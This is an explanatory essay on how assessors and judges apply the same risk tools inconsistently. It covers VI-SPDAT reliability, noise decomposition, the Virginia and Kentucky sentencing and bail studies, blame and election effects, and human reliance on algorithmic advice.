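Experts' choices about whom to work for may widen the gap. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. About 9 per cent would take capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Experts who agree on a score can also present it differently. According to *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, defence evaluators were more likely to favour reporting five-year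 reoffending rates, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates, which are higher.

A newer experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge how credible a statement was in a child sexual abuse case. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim in Germany) or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement. The participants were not scoring a risk tool and many were still students, so the result does not overturn the earlier one. It does suggest that people can weigh evidence in favour of the side that hired them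 without this changing their overall judgement.

### Scoring the same person months later

Homeless services do not usually send two people to assess the same client on the same day, so researchers rely on repeat assessments. Most of this work concerns the VI-SPDAT, a short questionnaire that more than 1,000 communities have used to decide who should get scarce housing first. Staff need little training to use it, and most of the answers are self-reported.

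Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) reports a study of one county in the American Midwest, where 89 per cent of people who took the VI-SPDAT twice got a different score the second time. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds, because the figure counts a change of one point the same as a change of ten, and some people's circumstances will have changed between the two interviews. But a single point can decide whether someone gets priority for a particular kind of housing. The first version of the questionnaire also had four items on which staff recorded their own impressions of the client. These varied between assessments, and the designers dropped them from the second version.

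*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* also reports that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Inconsistent scoring may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the questionnaire steers people with high scores towards housing with more support. If that support keeps them from becoming homeless again, the scores would look like poor predictors even if they had identified the right people.

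Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, analysed 57,767 Utah records of the VI-SPDAT, its version for families and the longer assessments that often follow them. Scores were more consistent when the same assessor did both assessments than when a different one did the second. The Utah researchers suggest that clients speak more openly to someone they know, according to a housing coalition's summary of their work, NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025). Scores may also match because an assessor misunderstands a question in the same way both times.

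Reliability in Utah fell notably when more than six months separated the assessments, probably in large part because people's circumstances had changed. The longer assessments were more reliable than the short questionnaires, perhaps because staff must complete more training before using them. The short form has done poorly elsewhere too. In *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat*, Fackler and Cronley (2025) reviewed nine studies and concluded that the form lacks stability, reliability and validity. They support some communities' decision to stop using it.

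### Honest disagreement, missing facts and adjusted answers

A low kappa or ICC indicates that assessors differ, but not why. To look for reasons, Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. One Virginia officer counted people as employed if they worked at least 20 hours a week, the threshold taught in training, whether or not they paid tax on the earnings. A colleague in the same agency thought the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count.

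Virginia's manual also lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of a history of drug abuse, without specifying how far back the treatment can be. One officer looked for documented evidence such as drug convictions and failed tests. Another relied on conversation, having learned that "a while" could mean three years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction. These are good-faith disagreements, like those over the undefined terms in Los Angeles. They can arise even if a tool uses only official records. The Public Safety Assessment counts earlier violent convictions, so somebody has to decide which crimes in the local code are violent. A pretrial manager told Riley that counties in her state had interpreted the same factors differently.

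Two assessors may also differ because one has less information. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment is a guide for assessing the risk of violence against partners, and early research found excellent agreement between assessors, with an ICC of 0.92. *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* reports that the ICC fell to 0.29 in a later study, in which the second assessor had only the first assessor's notes. The reviewers attributed the drop to incomplete information rather than real disagreement. That is plausible, although the ICC was still only 0.36 when the second assessor had recordings as well as notes.

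In Virginia, the tool requires an interview in jail, and a person who is not interviewed may have no score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided arranging the interview by reporting that the person had refused it. A judge may then take the missing score as evidence that the person would not cooperate. Studies that compare two completed forms leave these people out.

Other differences in scores are deliberate. One officer told Riley that when somebody was on the borderline between a recommendation of release and one of detention, the officer would "go back and play with it", changing the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually stayed the same, but when it changed, the officer sometimes kept the answer that helped the person, if it seemed legitimate.

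This officer looked at the total before settling on an answer, whereas an officer who honestly disagrees with a colleague about what counts as a job settles on an answer and accepts the resulting total. The questions are loose enough to allow either answer, so this isn't quite falsification. The experts in Murrie's experiment fall somewhere between honest disagreement and what this officer did, because their scores leaned towards one side, apparently without their intending it.

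Adjusted answers are hard to detect afterwards because there is no override to review. An unusually high number of totals just below the cut-off would be a clue, since honest mistakes should fall on both sides of it. Tests with invented cases, like Indiana's, are unlikely to reveal the practice because officers have no reason to adjust answers when the score won't affect a real person.

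## How differently do judges act on the same score?

Even when assessors fill in a form identically, two judges who receive the same score for similar people can make different decisions, with one sending the person to prison and the other sending them home. Breaking this variation, called noise, into parts helps show where it comes from. The usual method comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

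### Three kinds of noise

Take the gap between each judgement and the right answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here means the standard deviation of the judgements, so noise² is a variance, like the "variance from scoring" in the ICC formula. The two parts simply add up, so an agency gains from reducing either one, whatever the size of the other. Noise then splits again:

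noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise comes from differences between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise arises when a judge is harsh in some kinds of case and lenient in others, in a way that colleagues do not share. Occasion noise arises when the same person would decide the same case differently at another time.

In an invented example, three probation officers read the same three files, which already include risk scores, and each officer proposes a number of months of supervision.

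| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Officer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Officer B | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Officer C | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Case average** | **4** | **6** | **8** | **6** |

Noise is the variation within each column, not between columns, because the three cases may deserve different treatment. In Case 1 the proposals lie 2 below, 2 above and exactly on the average of 4, so their variance is (4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 3, or 2.67. The variance is 8.00 in Case 2 and 2.67 in Case 3. The average of the three variances, 4.44, is the total noise².

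Level noise depends only on the officers' averages. These are 4, 6 and 8 months, around an overall average of 6, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3, or 2.67. The remaining 1.78 is pattern noise. Officer A adds none of it, because A is exactly 2 months below the case average every time, so it all comes from Officers B and C. C is harsher than B on average, but proposes 2 months less than B in Case 1 and 6 months more in Case 2.

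If the officers compared their averages and corrected for them, the level noise would disappear. A would add 2 months to every proposal and C would subtract 2. But for the first person, B would still propose 6 months and C would propose 2, and for the second, B would propose 4 and C would propose 8.

Some of the 1.78 may really be occasion noise. Perhaps C read the second file at the end of a bad day. The only way to find out would be to give C the same file again once C has had time to forget it.

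The noise is 4.44 whatever the right answers are. If they were 3, 5 and 7 months, every case average would be 1 month too high, so bias² would be 1 and the mean squared error would be 5.44. Being able to measure noise without knowing the right answers is useful in courts, where people disagree about the right decision and selective labels hide many of the outcomes.

Court records are much less complete than this table. One judge decides each case, once, so nobody sees what a colleague would have done with the same person. Researchers can roughly estimate level noise by comparing the averages of judges who have similar cases. They can also look for patterns by comparing how judges treat particular groups. They mostly can't measure occasion noise.

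### One tick-box in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free some prison beds for people serving these longer terms, the legislature wanted courts to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and asked for a risk tool to identify them. Courts across the state have used the tool since July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

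A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points on the risk assessment and, if the total is below the cut-off, ticks a box on the front page labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". According to the draft paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a judge who wants the score has to look through the pages behind. Judges therefore get much the same recommendation for everyone in the low-risk group. The alternative may be probation or treatment, but for someone facing state prison it can also be a shorter stay in a local jail.

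In fiscal year 2016, Virginia's courts sentenced 3,396 people whom the tool had rated low risk. Of these, 42.2 per cent received an alternative sentence, and the rest went to jail or prison as the guidelines had proposed. The rate of alternative sentences ranged from 22 to 67 per cent across the state's 31 judicial circuits, and from 7 to 85 per cent across individual judges.

Judges also differed in how they sentenced higher-risk people. The tool did not recommend alternative sentences for this group, but 23.4 per cent received one, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. A person with a high score before one judge could therefore have a better chance of an alternative than a person with a low score before another. About a thousand eligible people had no score on record, and 39.7 per cent of them received an alternative, almost the same share as in the low-risk group.

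The range from 7 to 85 per cent exaggerates how much judges differ, because each judge sentences few low-risk people in a year. Virginia had about 160 judges in these courts, so each sentenced an average of 21 low-risk people. If every judge had the same underlying rate of 42 per cent, chance would still give the yearly rates a standard deviation of √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 21), or about 11 percentage points. The lowest and highest rates among the 160 judges would then be roughly 15 and 70 per cent.

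The circuits are a better guide because they average about 110 low-risk people each. By chance alone, nearly all circuits of that size would fall within ten points of the state average, but the actual circuits ranged from 20 points below it to 25 above. In an earlier brief on Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found a somewhat narrower range among Virginia's judges, from about 20 per cent to almost 70, and most of that spread is probably not due to chance.

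It is harder to say whether these differences between judges are noise. Virginia does not assign cases to judges at random, and a judge in a county without drug treatment may have no alternative to incarceration to offer. The people in the low-risk group also differ, since some face a few months in jail and others several years in prison. Stevenson and Doleac point out that nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and many of those pleas include a sentence that the two sides have already agreed, so a judge's rate partly reflects the local prosecutor's decisions.

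### Just below the cut-off and just above it

Differences between judges do not show whether the tool influences them. A judge who diverts 60 per cent of low-risk people might have done the same without it. To test for influence, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below and just above the cut-off. These people are much alike, but only those below the cut-off have a tick in the box. If sentences change sharply at that point, the tick is the likely reason.

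In the 2019 draft, people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) later estimated the difference at 1.75 months in *Online Appendix*, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from a few days to more than three months.

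This method would fail if officials had deliberately moved people across the cut-off, as one of the pretrial officers Riley interviewed sometimes did. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cut-off in defendants' age, race, sex or criminal record, and no obvious pile-up of scores just below it. But scores in Virginia cluster on multiples of three, so a small pile-up would be hard to see.

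Judges clearly paid attention to the tool's recommendations, but incarceration did not fall as the state had wanted. Judges diverted 34 per cent of eligible offenders before the tool was introduced and 33 per cent afterwards, according to the Stevenson and Doleac brief. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share diverted would have risen by as much as a quarter.

Sentencing might have been getting harsher for everyone, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, so Stevenson and Doleac also compared the change among people eligible for the tool with the change among those who were not. Relative to the ineligible group, the share of eligible people going to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point, and the share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points. Both figures, from the appendix, are small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error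 on the second allows for a fall in reoffending of at most about 0.2 points. Stevenson and Doleac's published article, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

If a ticked box shortens some defendants' sentences but the average sentence stays the same, other defendants' sentences must have become longer. Virginia's guidelines attached no penalty to an empty box, but the 2019 draft suggests that judges treated it as a mark against the defendant, so that jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. Sentences grew by about 10 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and shrank by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

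Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent for people with higher scores. Yet after the state introduced it, sentences for rape became about 24 per cent shorter on average, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Judges did give longer sentences to people just above the first cut-off than to people just below it. But they seem to have treated a low score as permission to be lenient, perhaps because it would protect them from criticism.

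### Leniency that most judges share

The nonviolent tool did not reduce crime, perhaps partly because it predicts reoffending poorly. It ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 58 times in 100, against 64 to 73 for the pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with more information, but its figure was only 59. They attribute the low figures to the tool's use on only nonviolent offenders, whose broadly similar records make them hard to rank by any method.

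Judges also disagreed with how the tool scored young people. In the version Virginia used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because the young are more impulsive and arguably less to blame.

In the 2019 draft, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and the same recommended sentence. This held on both sides of the cut-off. According to estimates in the appendix, young defendants received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than comparable older defendants did. The figure hardly changes when the comparison is limited to people sentenced by the same judge, so a few lenient judges with unusually young defendants cannot explain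 it.

Judges can all depart from a tool's advice and still be consistent with one another. If every judge in Virginia cut the sentence of anyone under 23 by a fifth, a young defendant would get the same result in any courtroom, even though the judges were not following the tool. A table of override rates does not separate low compliance with the tool from inconsistency between judges.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that Black defendants received sentences about 15 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The gap was still about 12 per cent among defendants sentenced by the same judge, so most of it arose within individual judges' caseloads. Stevenson and Doleac could not observe everything a judge knew about each case, so their figures do not establish why the gap exists.

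Stevenson and Doleac's draft found no sign that the tool had widened the racial gap across Virginia as a whole, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. But among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac describe this analysis as exploratory. If the finding holds, the same tool affected racial gaps differently depending on which judge used it.

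### If every judge had followed the advice

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing without discretion by replacing the sentences judges actually gave with the ones the tool's recommendations implied. They had to define strict adherence themselves, because "alternative punishment" can mean probation or a shorter jail term, and the tool did not recommend any particular sentence for people above the cut-off. They tried four definitions in the appendix.

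| What strict adherence means | Change in the share sent to jail or prison |
|---|---|
| No low-risk person goes to jail or prison | down 19 points |
| Low-risk people facing jail go free, and those facing prison get 12 months in jail | down 7 points |
| As in the row above, and each higher-risk person gets the average sentence for their score and guidelines | up 5 points |
| No low-risk person goes to jail or prison, and each higher-risk person gets that average sentence | down 7 points |

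Fewer people go to jail or prison under three of the four simulated policies. Giving higher-risk people a fixed sentence raises the incarceration rate by about 12 points, whichever rule applies to the low-risk group. This is likely because the average sentence is above zero if even one person in the group went to prison, so giving everyone the average incarcerates the whole group, including people whom judges had let go home. The 5-point rise in the third row therefore comes partly from how the simulation handles averages.

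The reduction would have left young people worse off relative to older people. In practice, introducing the tool raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older people, according to the 2019 draft. If judges had strictly followed the tool, the relative increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have grown by around half relative to older people's. Judges' discretion shielded young people from most of this, but it also kept many low-risk older people in prison.

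The simulation cannot show whether the trade-off would have been worthwhile. Because of selective labels, Stevenson and Doleac did not try to estimate reoffending under strict adherence. They also assumed that everyone else would behave the same way, but prosecutors who knew that a score would decide the sentence might have bargained over charges differently or filled in fewer forms.

### Kentucky's drift back

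Kentucky went further than Virginia by making leniency the default. Its pretrial tool scored people from 0 to 24 based on 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the arrest, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the case and reported the risk level but not the score. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether to require money bail for release.

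Before June 2011, the officer could leave the risk level out of the call. A new law then required officers to include it and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk people. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Stevenson studied more than 1.5 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. When the state switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, the share again rose and then fell.

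The share of defendants released from jail rose much less than the share for whom judges waived money bail. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the release rate rose from 63 to 67 per cent, according to Stevenson and Doleac, whereas full compliance with the default would have added 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years it was below its starting level. The two measures differ because waiving bail for someone who would have paid it anyway doesn't change the number of people released.

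Both series track only that state over time, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the rise or the decline. In New Jersey, by contrast, the jail population fell steeply after the state adopted a risk tool as part of a much wider bail overhaul.

Kentucky's judges varied as widely as Virginia's. Some released more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk people without money bail, and others released almost none. The median judge released 37 per cent this way, and so overrode the default about two times in three.

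The decline adds a source of inconsistency that comparing judges at one moment would not reveal. Two people with the same score, before the same judge, could face different odds because police arrested one in 2011 and the other in 2015. Virginia's judges also seem to have used their tool less over time. The judges were returning to old habits, which differs from ordinary occasion noise, such as the variation between a judge's good and bad days. An agency that checks compliance only in a tool's first year would miss this change.

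### The same default for Black and white defendants

Albright focuses on the default itself. Kentucky's officers calculated risk levels the same way before and after the law, so the law changed the recommended action but not the prediction. About 90 per cent of cases qualified for the lenient default, whereas judges had been giving lenient bail in 32 per cent. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

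High-risk people are a useful comparison group because the law set no default for them. Relative to that group, lenient bail became about 50 per cent more common among low- and moderate-risk people after June 2011. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had never asked about risk levels before and now had to hear them.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk labels before the law by comparing people with scores just above and below the line between low and moderate risk. The default was the same on both sides, so a jump in judges' decisions at the line must come from the label. The jump was 6.7 percentage points before the law and 8.3 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the labels in about 81 per cent of cases (6.7 ÷ 8.3). After allowing for the other 19 per cent, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30 to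 40 per cent more common for people near the cut-off.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024), an earlier draft, reports the effect separately by race. The default raised the chance of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to receive lenient bail. The gap also appears between Black and white defendants with identical scores, so differences in the scores cannot explain it.

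Higher scores explain some of the overall gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because fewer of them qualified. They were actually 9.3 points less likely, and the remaining 6 points came from judges' use of discretion.

Albright found that the racial difference in overrides came mainly from judges with many Black defendants, who overrode the default more often for everybody, rather than from individual judges overriding it more readily when the defendant was Black. When the calculation allows for each judge responding differently to the new law, the racial difference shrinks by three-quarters and is no longer statistically significant.

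An invented pair of judges shows how this works. Every defendant in the table has the same score.

| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in a rural county | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Judge in a city | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| **Both courts together** | **69 of 140 (49%)** | **21 of 60 (35%)** |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but the two courts together have a 14-point racial gap. The gap comes entirely from level noise, or something that looks like it, because the harsher judge works where more Black people live. If both courts had the same share of Black defendants, the difference between the judges would produce no racial gap.

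Kentucky's population makes such a result likely. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 per cent. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the default by about 4 points less. This relationship remained when Albright accounted for judges' length of service, race and sex, the competitiveness of their elections, and local crime rates. It lost statistical significance when Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so the difference may have more to do with urban or rural location than with race. The introduction to Albright's 2025 draft focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and does not mention the racial comparison.

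Virginia and Kentucky seem to have had different problems, though the two studies measure slightly different things. In Virginia, most of the racial gap in sentences remained among people before the same judge. In Kentucky, most of the gap that opened after the law came from differences between judges, so checking each judge's overrides for unequal treatment of Black and white defendants would have missed most of it.

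## Why do people with the same tool use it differently?

The share of low-risk people whom Virginia's judges diverted ranged from 7 to 85 per cent, and researchers later asked the judges about this variation. People may depart from a tool's advice for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistake. They may disagree with the tool's purpose, lack the services its advice requires, worry about public blame, distrust the score, or be saving a limited number of overrides for a better case.

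### Different ideas of what a sentence is for

*Assessing Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) describes a survey that Garrett, Monahan and their colleagues posted to every circuit judge in Virginia. Slightly more than half replied, 85 in all. About eight in ten of them thought that the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the chance of another offence, and about as many said they were familiar with the tool. But only about half said they "always" or "almost always" considered its result. A third said they "usually" did, which leaves roughly one in six who considered it less often. About a third also said that they relied mainly on their own experience.

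Judges disagree about using risk scores partly because they disagree about the purpose of punishment. On a retributive view, a sentence should depend only on how much blame the person deserves for a crime already committed, so a forecast of future crime is irrelevant. On a utilitarian view, punishment should prevent future crime, so the forecast matters a great deal. Garrett and Monahan describe most risk-based sentencing as a compromise of the kind Norval Morris proposed, in which blame sets the maximum punishment and the judge may consider risk within that limit. Virginia's tool suits that compromise, but the state leaves judges free to reject it.

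A retributivist judge who ignores the ticked box is disagreeing with the legislature about policy rather than misjudging anyone's risk, so a more accurate score would not settle the disagreement.

Other objections are factual. About 12 per cent of the judges were uncomfortable with the tool or preferred to trust their own judgement, and one said of the worksheets, "I also don't go to psychics." The comparison is unfair, because when the state checked the tool in 2012, courts had convicted 12 per cent of the low-risk drug offenders of another felony within three years, compared with 44 per cent of the higher-risk ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool ranked people only modestly better than chance, so giving it limited weight is easier to justify than giving it none.

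The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match a judge's opinions to that judge's sentences. Judges who care about risk assessment may also have been more likely to reply. The answers show that attitudes differ, but not how much of the spread in sentencing those attitudes explain.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, studied pretrial judges' decisions rather than their statements. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent. Judges who departed from the tool's advice often gave more weight than it did to the person's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

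This extra weight may or may not be an error. The tool has already counted the criminal record, so a judge who gives it more weight when estimating risk may be counting it twice. But a judge who is stricter about serious charges may accept the tool's estimate and worry more about the harm that could result. The judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict how often the judge followed the tool, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything Anwar and colleagues knew about the judges.

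### Nowhere to send people

Many Virginia judges gave a more practical explanation, a shortage of local alternatives such as outpatient drug treatment. Seventy per cent rated these alternatives "less than adequate", and another 5 per cent called them "virtually non-existent". One wrote that "bona fide alternative programs must first exist" before anyone could say whether a judge was complying with the tool. Three-quarters said that more alternatives would change their sentencing.

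This explanation is convenient for judges because it puts the responsibility on somebody else. Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan (2019), in *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders*, tested it by comparing sentences with the treatment available in each judicial circuit. They measured how many people used local mental health and drug services, how many the services could take, and how much they cost per resident. The measures agreed closely. They then looked only at alternative sentences that involved no jail time, leaving out those that replaced a prison term with a shorter stay in a local jail.

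Garrett and Monahan report that judges imposed alternatives without jail 44 per cent of the time in the circuits with the fewest treatment resources and 71 per cent of the time in those with the most. These are probably shares of the people who received some alternative, because only 42 per cent of low-risk people statewide received any, and about half of all alternatives included jail. If so, treatment resources are clearly linked to the kind of alternative a judge picks, but less certainly to whether the judge diverts anybody at all.

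The link is also only a correlation. Places that pay for treatment may have different prosecutors, defendants and judges from places that don't. Differences in local services can't easily explain why two judges in the same courthouse disagree. The researchers claim only that resources are "one explanation" for the variation.

To the extent that this explanation is right, the judge need not have made an error. A judge may agree that someone is low risk and want to send that person to treatment, but find that the nearest programme has no places. Training the judge to trust the tool would not help in this case. The result is still unfair to the defendant, whose sentence depends partly on the local health budget.

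### Who takes the blame

A judge can be proven wrong for releasing someone but not for jailing them, because no one learns what a jailed person would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This imbalance gives cautious people a reason to be harsh even when they believe the risk is low.

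Albright built this into a simple model of bail, in which the judge compares the expected damage to their reputation from each choice. In the invented example below, a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing a hearing or being rearrested after release, and money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping that person in jail. The judge puts the damage from jailing someone at 10. The damage from being blamed for a release that goes wrong is 30 at first, but 20 once the legislature has recommended release.

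| | Before the recommendation | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of money bail | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Expected cost of release without it | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| **Less costly choice for the judge** | **Money bail** | **Release** |

The judge forecasts a 20 per cent risk throughout, but decides differently because the legislature now shares the blame. If recommendations only informed judges about risk, Kentucky's 2011 law should have made no difference for judges who already knew the risk level. The model that includes blame predicts that judges will set more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk people and make no change for high-risk people.

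The second prediction held. Lenient bail near the cut-off rose by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points against a comparison rate of 16 per cent, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. Albright could give only a range because some judges had not been using the risk levels before the law.

A second test avoids that complication. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had scored zero, with no earlier convictions, missed hearings or pending cases. A judge would have seen immediately that they were low risk, so the label would have added little information. Before the law, 66 per cent of them received lenient bail. After it, their rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants.

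These results are good evidence that a recommendation influences judges apart from the information in the score, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing took slightly less effort than giving a reason. In another summary, Albright refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

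Albright does give examples of officials deflecting or facing blame. Judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after someone given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

If blame affects how judges use a tool, they should use the same tool differently when the public is watching them more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this by comparing bail judges in competitive partisan elections with judges who were not up for re-election. Their data cover 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019 (online appendix). Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention for 20 per cent of defendants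 in each group, so their cases were similar in that respect.

Judges in both groups usually overrode advice to detain, releasing about two-thirds of the people the tool recommended detaining before trial. Just before an election, the judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow that advice, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards.

A defendant's risk does not depend on the date of the judge's election, so for at least some defendants, the same judges must have been either too harsh before the vote or too lenient at other times. Rates of missed hearings and rearrest changed little, which suggests the extra detention had little benefit, though a study with 17 such judges could miss a small one. In Kentucky it is harder to tell who was wrong. If fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, the recommendation may have moved them closer to the decisions they would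 have made without that fear.

Judges can also cite a score to justify a decision it did not influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They were trying to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny at the same time. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports a harsh decision will appear from the transcript to rely on it heavily.

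### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Automation bias means relying too much on automated advice. People may then fail to act because the system gave no warning, or act on a recommendation that is wrong.

An override rate cannot show whether an officer relies on a tool too little or too much. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 20. A colleague overrides 20 sound recommendations instead and so makes 40 errors, 20 by rejecting good advice and 20 by accepting bad advice. Both officers have an override rate of 20 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance and accepting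 incorrect advice over-reliance.

Researchers therefore need tasks with a known right answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify military targets. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education.

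The cadets were less prone to misjudge the advice than the public, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability. Their training in military technology and AI may have helped, but people who choose and get into West Point also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets received only a few bonus points on a course for taking part.

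Aversion to a tool's advice can do serious harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Medical research has concentrated on the opposite error, which is following wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a common measure of this automation bias, which is how often people change a right answer after receiving wrong advice. It also cites an earlier pooled analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26 per cent. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more such errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had less reason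 to keep checking.

People given the same faulty advice differ in whether they catch it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. So two equally skilled officers could respond differently to the same wrong score if one was busy and the other had time to spare.

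Evidence on aversion to AI is extensive, but much of it comes from consumers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended strongly on the setting. MIT Sloan reports that another meta-analysis covered more than 160 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they believe both that it is more capable than a human and that the task does not need a personal approach.

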